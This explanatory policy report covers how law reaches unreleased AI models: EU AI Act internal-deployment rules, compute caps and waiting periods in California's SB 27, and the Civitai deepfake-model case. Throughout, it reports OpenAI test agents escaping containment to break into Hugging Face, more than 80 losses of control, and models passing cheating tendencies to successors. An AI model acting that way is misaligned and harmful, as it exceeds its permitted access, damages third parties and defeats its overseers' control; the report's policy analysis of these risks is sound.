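The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". A company that has its staff use an AI agent in Europe therefore seems to fall under the Act, even if it never sells the agent.

The rules for general-purpose models are less clear, because they refer only to placing a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, may extend them to models used internally. It treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent is usually such a system, since it combines a model with tools and access to company computers.

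But the same recital exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to SAIG's guide for model providers, this excludes purely internal models in principle. An agent that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might be essential to that product. A prototype that only takes security tests probably isn't, though one that breaks into another company's systems might affect the rights of people whose data is there. Only a court can settle the point, because recitals guide judges but do not bind them.

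The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety testing group Apollo Research, gives four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and considers objections to them, including this exemption. Kwon and Casper, who rely heavily on Pistillo's analysis, think the exemption suits a model that scientists build to study misbehaviour, but not an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models. Their agreement with Pistillo adds little independent support because both readings rest on largely the same argument, which no court has tested.

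Even on the broad reading, officials would learn less about an internal model than about a public one. Developers that signed the code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Office mainly gets the company's general description of how it manages risk. But the code requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious incidents, and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code therefore fits the July break-in better than SB 53 does, if the Act covers the model at all.

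### The investigations and California's lawsuit

Officials have relied mostly on older powers. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. A group of 15 states demanded transparency from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. California opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October. Duball mentions press reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, and by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

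California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all of these cases and answered subpoenas largely with published material.

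OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The other remedies could matter much more. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could govern how a company tests a model it never sells, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the company.

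The suit shows that a state doesn't need a special AI law to act on an unreleased model. But Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and he might never have learned of the incident if the agents had left Hugging Face alone.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a more direct measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models.

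### Employees' concerns and outside auditors

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios gave no figure for "many", so the report is better evidence that the worry exists than of how common it is.

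Keeping a dangerous model in-house prevents customers from misusing it. But it leaves the developer with the fewest legal duties for its riskiest model, because most duties begin at release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July break-in supports that view, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

Outside auditors could give the public some independent information about such models. OpenAI let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour in the incident and publish their own report. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for the two groups. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information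 and broken company rules. The public can't judge who was right, but an auditor's access depends on what the company permits. SB 53 does not list disclosures to private evaluators among those it protects.

On 29 September the Trump administration signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that commits them to more internal oversight and independent audits. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

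The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might audit against. Starting early could still help if they use the time to learn how each company works. But the commitments are nonbinding, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make them more specific. A company that pays an auditor and decides what the auditor may see also has a good deal of influence over the result.

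Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, so until then any audits of American developers will mostly be voluntary.

### The case against wider duties

Developers have good reasons to keep some information about internal models secret. A description of an unreleased model and its training would help competitors. A state office that collected such descriptions from every leading developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and a small agency might protect the information less well than the companies do. Public records laws could also expose it unless legislators add exemptions.

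Kwon and Casper accept this concern but point out that other industries have dealt with it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before they test a drug on people. Officials handle valuable secrets in both cases. But these systems needed secure premises, trained staff and years of practice, and few governments employ many people who could interpret a frontier model's test results.

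Cost is another objection. A developer may make hundreds of internal versions of a model and discard most of them within weeks. If every change required an assessment, staff would spend much of their time documenting models that no one uses again. OpenAI says its new, stricter precautions have caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figures and has an interest in how regulators see the burden, but its decision to hold back its largest planned training run makes its claim of delays credible.

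The strongest objection to regulating unreleased models is that it could hinder safety research. Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. Scientists also train models to deceive or cheat so they can learn to detect such behaviour. A law that required public-release safeguards on every internal model would prevent this work or make its results useless. It could also discourage developers from looking for problems if each one they found led to a report and perhaps a lawsuit.

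This is a reason to regulate the surroundings of a test rather than the model's behaviour in it. OpenAI could have run ExploitGym without refusals while keeping its monitors on and isolating the test more securely, which is roughly what it now does. Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a system does, including whether it can reach sensitive computers or runs with reduced safeguards. The rules would then cover a prototype under test even if nobody had "deployed" it.

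Officials would still have trouble checking compliance. They could sensibly ask whether the company relies on a system for important work, but the answer would come from the company itself. A limit on the total computing power used to run an internal model would be easier to verify from records, though it could cover a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly. Proposed waiting periods before internal use are similarly hard to check, because someone has to establish when the use began.

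A broader duty to report incidents would avoid most of these objections. California could require a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment and enters someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer would not have to disclose its methods, limit its experiments or decide whether its use was "extensive", and it should already be telling the victim. The rule would not prevent incidents by itself, and it would miss any that the developer failed to notice. But officials would have learned, without a subpoena, about any of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control that had spread beyond the company.

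## Proposals to limit the use of unreleased models in AI research

A wider duty to report incidents would alert officials when an unreleased model breaks into someone else's computers, but not when a company uses the model internally to help build its successor. People who want to slow AI development have proposed two limits on that work. One would cap the share of computing power a company uses for research, and the other would make its researchers wait before using a new model. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, combines both limits.

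### Models that help build other models

Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and uses it to write training code, create practice tasks and score the answers for model B. B then does the same for model C, which the company releases in the autumn. If A tends to reward cheating on tasks that are hard to check, its scores could pass that tendency to B, and B's could pass it to C. Outsiders could not look for the fault until they had access to C, and they would then have to trace it back through two unreleased models.

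If each model shortens the work of building the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, testers also get less time with each new model.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which predates the current proposals, argued against treating an undeployed system as safe. It called for earlier tests and better forecasts of a model's abilities before training begins. A rule that only delays release could make things worse, because the developer would keep using its best model for research while everyone else fell further behind. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays "unless you also delay development and internal deployment".

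### Measuring how much research models do

How urgent these limits are depends partly on how much models can already contribute to AI research, which is hard to measure. Much research work consists of writing code, preparing data, starting experiments and finding out why they crashed. An agent that does all this well can save a company a great deal of time, even if it never produces a good research idea.

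Different measures can therefore produce very different results. Suppose a test required a model to invent a training method as good as one that people had found but the model had never seen. A model could fail this test and still do most of the labour in a laboratory. Even a model that did most of the labour might be unable to replace the people who decide what to try.

Outsiders can usually test only public models, and those tests would understate what a company can do with a stronger model it hasn't released. Employees who use the unreleased model every day can judge this better, though people can be wrong about how much time a tool saves them.

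### Capping the share of compute spent on research

A cap requires a reliable record of how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database with an entry for every workload, meaning any job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the type of chip, the period, the number of chip-hours and other details that depend on the kind of work.

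| Workload | Who ran it | What else the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of a model | The employee's or team's key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; links to research jobs it launched |
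| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; tokens; transcript; a link to the work it monitors |

The records leave out transcripts whose data the company has agreed not to keep. An auditor can use the links to follow a chain of work, for example from the request an engineer gave a coding agent to the forty experiments the agent then started.

The company then converts its hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, by multiplying the hours on each type of chip by a ratio and adding up the results. The ratio could come from the processing measure in the American export rules, which is about 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 15,824 for the H100. An hour on a B200 would then count as about 2.3 hours on an H100. A ratio based on memory speed would be different, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

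People and AI classifiers then sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using a model internally to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company estimates its idle compute separately, including spare chips and new racks that nobody has switched on.

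Here is a two-week account for an invented company with about 7,200 H100s and 9,800 B200s.

| Use | H100 hours | B200 hours | H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,800,000 | 48% |
| Serving customers | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 30% |
| Other research | 570,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 | 8% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 6% |
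| Idle | 340,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 8% |
| Total | 2,410,000 | 3,300,000 | 10,000,000 | 100% |

Under a 20% cap, the company could spend only 2 million hours on capabilities research. It would have to use the other 2.8 million for something else or leave the chips idle. In Dean and Larsen's own illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and the share for serving customers is then 51%.

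Because the cap is a percentage of a company's total computing time, it allows more research as the company buys chips. Once the hypothetical company's total reached 24 million hours, the 20% cap would allow 4.8 million hours of research, as much as the company did before the cap. The cap also favours developers with many paying customers, because serving them adds to the total.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks and having an outside auditor verify it. They don't think the basic method could withstand a company determined to hide research, but they argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an estimate for a future system, and no one has measured it in a real audit. If it means 6% of total compute, a company reporting 20% might actually be using 26% for research, nearly a third more than the cap allows.

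### Waiting before a new model may be used

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

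A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight would, in practice, always give a different string, so the auditor can later check, without holding the weights, that staff are using the model the company filed.

Suppose the period is 10 days and a developer saves a checkpoint on 1 March.

1. The developer works out whether the rule covers the model. It does if any checkpoint in the same family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and if the model is above a minimum level meant to exclude harmless ones. A developer that wrongly decides its model isn't covered would face a penalty.
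2. It calculates the hash and files it with the auditor the same day.
3. Until 11 March, staff test the checkpoint for safety. They may also keep training it, but they may not have it write research code or analyse experiments.
4. On 11 March the wait ends, and staff may start using that checkpoint for other work.

If training produces a better version on 6 March, that version has different weights and needs its own filing, so staff can't use it until 16 March. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, subject to confirmation by the standards body or legislature.

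annawang considered blocking further training during the wait as well and decided against it. Developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up in the meantime, so the next model might be a bigger jump.

Ten days is short by current testing standards. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk under the EU's code of practice. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period of pre-release access among recent models at the time.

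Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about.

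A 60-day wait has little effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a company finishes a new model every two months, the wait keeps its researchers about one model behind. This reasoning doesn't depend on the speculative forecast behind the exact numbers. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer gap, allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to be used for AI research.

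### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are also sponsors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but didn't name them.

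The most detailed account of the bill's provisions is *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues endorse the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, which is a reason for some caution about their hopes for its effect but makes their criticisms more persuasive.

The bill covers any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as the EU's threshold, and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for that research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

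The waiting period starts when a model's weights last changed, and applies to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. During the wait, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security. The developer must not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier designs or training methods. This ban is narrower than annawang's. A company's customers could use a new model before its own researchers could, and its accounting or sales staff could presumably use it on the first day.

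| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Becker introduces the bill |
| 4 January 2027 | The legislative session starts in earnest |
| 1 April 2027 | The cap and the waiting period would begin |
| July 2027 | The state's Office of Emergency Services could start limiting the pace of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of companies' reports would become compulsory |

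The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be. The Office of Emergency Services would review both every quarter. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, also left blank, whichever is higher. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

April is very early for a California law to take effect. Such laws normally start in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Lifland and colleagues worry that even April could be too late, because their median forecasts for an AI researcher better than any human fall between May 2027 and the end of that year. They think the bill might gain a year or so, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

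Their other main worry is the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Because algorithms keep improving, the exemption would cover more capable models every year without any change in the law. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and their use of compute. Lifland and colleagues say the reports would include employee surveys on how much the models help with the work. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes independent evaluators who would verify the reports, but Lifland and colleagues read that requirement as starting 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would have no power to audit the figures itself. A companion bill, AB 1, might help fill that gap. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, says in *RTFB* that AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside the companies.

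### What counts as research, and who decides

Both limits depend on a definition of research that nobody has made precise. For example, a team might build a tool to catch models cheating on coding tasks. The tool would make models more trustworthy, but it would also give developers a more accurate score to train on, which would make models better at coding. Dean and Larsen concede that there are many such cases, and they count mixed work as capabilities research.

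That rule makes relabelling harder, but it puts some safety work under the cap, where it has to compete for chips with the next big training run. A company under commercial pressure might cut the safety work first. SB 27 partly addresses this with the power to require a minimum amount of computing power for safety work. A strict waiting period would also hinder safety research, because staff could test a new model but not use it as a research assistant, so they would be studying a stronger system with the help of a weaker one. SB 27's exception for safety and security looks broad enough to avoid this, but that breadth also makes it easier to describe ordinary research as safety work.

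To discourage relabelling, Dean and Larsen would have companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that they classed as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to compute. If relabelled work made up 5% of that compute, a sample of 30 would have about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of missing it. Two samples in a row would both miss it less than 5% of the time. But an auditor still has to recognise the project from the company's description, and research that a company pays others to do might not appear in the records. Lifland and colleagues say SB 27 is weaker here because it lets each developer choose how to measure its compute.

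Even people in the industry who favour pacing disagree about the cap. Mowshowitz reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support SB 27, but that an AI researcher who writes as Roon was worried about limits set as a fraction of compute. A year earlier, Mowshowitz wouldn't have endorsed such a bill because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because self-improving AI may be less than a year away, though readers who doubt that forecast have much less reason to accept the risk.

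### Foreign rivals and federal law

California can't easily enforce a cap on a developer in Beijing, and Chinese companies are not far behind American ones. In hacking tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released to selected users four months earlier. That gap is close to the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would result from a 60-day wait. American developers could lose their lead if they were slowed by a year, at least on tasks like these.

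If the United States capped the use of unreleased models in AI research, how much of their lead American developers lost would depend on how Chinese developers keep up. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying the answers of American models, slower American progress would slow them too. If they rely mostly on their own research, it would not, and their main constraint would be their supply of chips. An American cap would therefore be easier to defend alongside effective chip controls or an agreement under which China accepted similar limits.

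Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other federal proposals would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Even if Congress leaves SB 27 alone, a company could challenge it in court, as xAI did with a California requirement that called for only a summary of its training data.

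## Model-hosting sites and payment companies: the Civitai case

Caps and waiting periods restrain a developer that keeps its model's weights private. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control who uses them, and the easiest place to intervene is the website where people download them.

Civitai is one such site, used mainly for image models. In May 2025 it decided to remove every model made to depict a real person, largely because it needed companies willing to process its customers' payments. Within two months, thousands of these models were available on another site.

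### Small files that teach a model a face

Image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux turn a written description into a picture. Both have open weights, so a user can fine-tune them to draw a particular person. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a new file as large as the original. Most people on Civitai instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a grid of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin grids, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The software then runs the model with

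*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The number *r* is small, often 16. If *W* is 3,072 by 3,072, it has about 9.4 million weights, while *B* and *A* together have 98,304, about 1% as many. The add-on is therefore quick to download, but it does nothing without the base model.

This split between two files makes the harm easier to limit. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that interventions further upstream tend to be blunter. Restricting Flux would affect every designer and animator who uses it, whereas an add-on named after an actress has a single purpose, and a host can delete it without affecting the base model.

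### What a hosting site controls

A hosting site does more than store files, and it can change each of its functions separately.

| Function | At Civitai | What the site can change | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Kept add-ons for users to download | Delete a file or refuse the upload | Copies already downloaded |
| Search | Let uploaders add tags such as "Celebrity" | Hide files with a given tag | People who have a direct link |
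| Ranking | Displayed downloads and upvotes | Leave a file out of lists of popular models | People who search for it by name |
| Payment | Sold Buzz, a currency for tips and rewards | Stop a file from earning | People who share for free |
| Running models | Generated images in exchange for Buzz | Block a model or a type of request | People with a suitable computer |

The payment function also created demand for new files. In 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for the best model of a chosen style or person. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that many bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

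### Counting the add-ons

The best evidence of the scale comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The study used Civitai's public data interface to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. An initial check found that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five carried the LoRA tag.

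The researchers used a second sample to find out whom the models depicted. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, dropped those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,083 were made to depict real people, and 2,008 of those (96%) depicted women.

The larger count depends on uploaders tagging their files accurately, and it omits anything people made for themselves or shared privately. Download counts don't measure how many people were involved or how many pictures they made. The researchers avoided generating images for ethical reasons, so they judged each file's purpose from its listing. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind, whose image models compete with open ones, but anyone could have repeated the count from the same public data.

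The listings suggest that many of the models were meant for making sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", although Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The ban covered the pictures displayed on the site, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with ordinary portraits. Some targets were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

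Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made to produce realistic images of minors. Enforcement would also have been easier because few accounts uploaded "Celebrity" models. Only 2,804 had done so, and one of them had posted 975.

### Payment companies step in

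A website that takes card payments depends on a payment processor, a company that passes charges to the banks and card networks. The networks can penalise a bank if its merchants break network rules, so processors have a reason to drop a risky customer even if that customer has broken no law.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several categories of sexual content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also stopped content depicting real people from earning money and made that content harder to find. At that point, the site still kept the files in storage.

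This did not satisfy Civitai's payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships with a card. On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, but this secured only further talks. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to be finished that week.

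*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Three days before the announcement, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, when the person shown asks them to. The law covers images, not the models that make them, and it gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. It may have influenced Civitai's decision, but it can't explain a deadline of one week.

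Payment companies had so much influence because the site needed revenue. The add-on makers earned very little. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for "Celebrity" models at about 1.5 million Buzz ($1,500), roughly four cents per file. Bounties may have paid better, but most uploaders probably weren't making add-ons for money, so stopping tips alone would have changed little.

### Where the files went

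Many users and creators moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Other files went to Hugging Face, a general model-sharing site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models there. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford count. Users were uploading almost 2,400 a month to Civitai in December 2024, so it is a smaller share of what Civitai held by May. Nobody knows how many other models people kept on their own computers or shared in private groups.

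Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter than Civitai's. When Hawkins and colleagues examined them, the rules prohibited content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover an add-on that depicts a real person, whatever its sample pictures showed. The researchers still found 197 such models on Hugging Face in December 2024. They found no mention of consent in any of the listings they examined, and concluded that the company seemed to wait for complaints. A host that relies on complaints will probably miss most re-uploads, because few people know that a stranger has made a model of them.

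The Oxford figures give some reason to doubt that moving to a general site makes the files harder to find. The 197 models on Hugging Face together had about 78,000 downloads a month, or nearly 400 each. The 1,884 hand-labelled models on Civitai averaged about 790 downloads each over their whole time on the site. The comparison is rough, because automated software can inflate download counts and a few popular models may account for most of the downloads.

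People can also make a new add-on to replace a deleted one. The tutorials and listings that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed suggest that this takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The ban therefore mostly deterred people who would download a finished model but wouldn't make one. That could still be a large group, since the average "Celebrity" model had more than 400 downloads.

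Removal might work somewhat better on a very large language model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is thousands of times the size of a typical add-on, and few people can store or run it. But the companies and governments best able to misuse such a model could easily keep a copy, and a payment processor would have little reason to object to a general-purpose model with many lawful users.

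### Making the tool itself illegal

The UK has instead used criminal law against models made to produce child sexual abuse images. The images were already illegal there, even when AI-generated, but a model fine-tuned to make them was not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer one. A "thing" includes a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

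A host that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The exemption doesn't require the host to search for these files, but if the police or a charity reported one, the host would then know about it and have to act. Hosts abroad are harder to prosecute. The offence covers conduct overseas by UK nationals and organisations, and by UK residents if the act is also a crime where it is done. To prosecute an American host, the authorities would probably have to argue that supplying a British user counts as acting in Britain.

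The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise existing models. It describes an anonymous web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Such models have no innocent use, but the purpose of a celebrity add-on is harder to prove because the same file can produce a newspaper-style portrait or pornography.

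The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 takes effect only when ministers set a date. In late August the official text still marked it as not in force. Powell's *MOJ circular* lists four sections of the Act that had newly taken effect by 9 November. Section 72 is not among them, so the offence had apparently not started by then, though the circular is weak evidence because it covers only part of the Act.

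A related offence covering tools that make fake intimate images has moved faster. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists it among the changes that took effect on 29 June, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance in October. A separate ban on individuals creating or requesting such images of adults took effect on 6 February under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. That ban is harder to enforce because a user may make a picture at home and show it to nobody, while suppliers have to advertise.

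The EU goes further than the UK in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems specifically intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that lack adequate safeguards if producing such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result "without significant technical modification", according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines. This second ban can apply to the developer of a general image model, whereas the British offence is designed not to. Its effect on open-weight models may depend on whether installing a ready-made add-on counts as a significant modification, since doing so takes almost no effort but changes what the model can do.

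These laws are too new to judge by results. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That figure is a count of images, not of the models that made them, and it partly depends on how much the charity searched.

### Who should decide

Payment companies moved much faster than lawmakers. Civitai's ban came almost a year before the UK Act became law, and it affected thousands of files without anyone having to identify users. Acting this early helped women whose likenesses were on the site a good deal, because they could otherwise have asked Civitai to remove a model of them only if they knew it existed.

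But the payment companies were not accountable to anyone outside the industry for what they chose to restrict. The new rule covered any depiction of a real person, including content suitable for children, so it removed harmless portraits and political satire along with pornography. A private company can impose such a restriction through a contract, whereas a legislature would have to defend it in public and, in the United States, would probably lose in court on free-speech grounds.

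Payment companies have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe refused all adult businesses, including sex workers selling images of themselves, but handled payments for sites where people made sexual images of others without consent.

Payment pressure also affects some hosts more than others. It works best on a site that sells to the public by card and has no other large source of income. Hugging Face sells services to businesses and has investors who value it in the billions, so a dispute over one category of uploads threatens it less. A site that charges nothing, or takes only cryptocurrency, can ignore card companies.

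Governments could keep some of the speed while making the decisions easier to challenge. A law could define the prohibited files narrowly, require hosts to remove them once notified, and let uploaders appeal. Hosts could also ask for evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. An actor could then license her own likeness, and the people depicted wouldn't have to find the models themselves. But hosts would have to check the evidence and detect uploaders who disguise a real person under an invented name.

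## Arguments for and against acting before deployment

Earlier limits on image models might have prevented some of the harm on Civitai, but they would also have restricted harmless uses. Much of the argument about when to regulate AI is about this trade-off.

### Harms that can't wait

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or happens quickly. A lender can reconsider an application that a biased system rejected, but nobody can undo votes that people cast after seeing a fake video the night before an election. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Some harm happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered the break-in.

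The timing of a rule also affects who bears the burden first. Developers pay to comply with a preventive rule and usually pass the cost on to customers. If the law applies only after harm occurs, victims bear that harm and then have to sue, which is slow and often not worthwhile for a small loss.

The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm, but it works poorly on a company that couldn't pay the damages. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company can't lose more than $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

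The main argument for waiting is that lawmakers have to predict a harm to prevent it, and their predictions about general-purpose technology are often wrong. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. If a government acts after harm occurs, it can learn what actually goes wrong. Early rules can also do irreversible harm, for instance by delaying a model that would have helped researchers find a drug sooner. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for early rules against severe harms, but a much weaker one for early rules in general.

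### Are there fewer companies to reach?

A court needs a defendant it can identify and compel to appear. When the person misusing a model is anonymous or abroad, a government may do better to act on a supplier. This works best if there are only a few suppliers.

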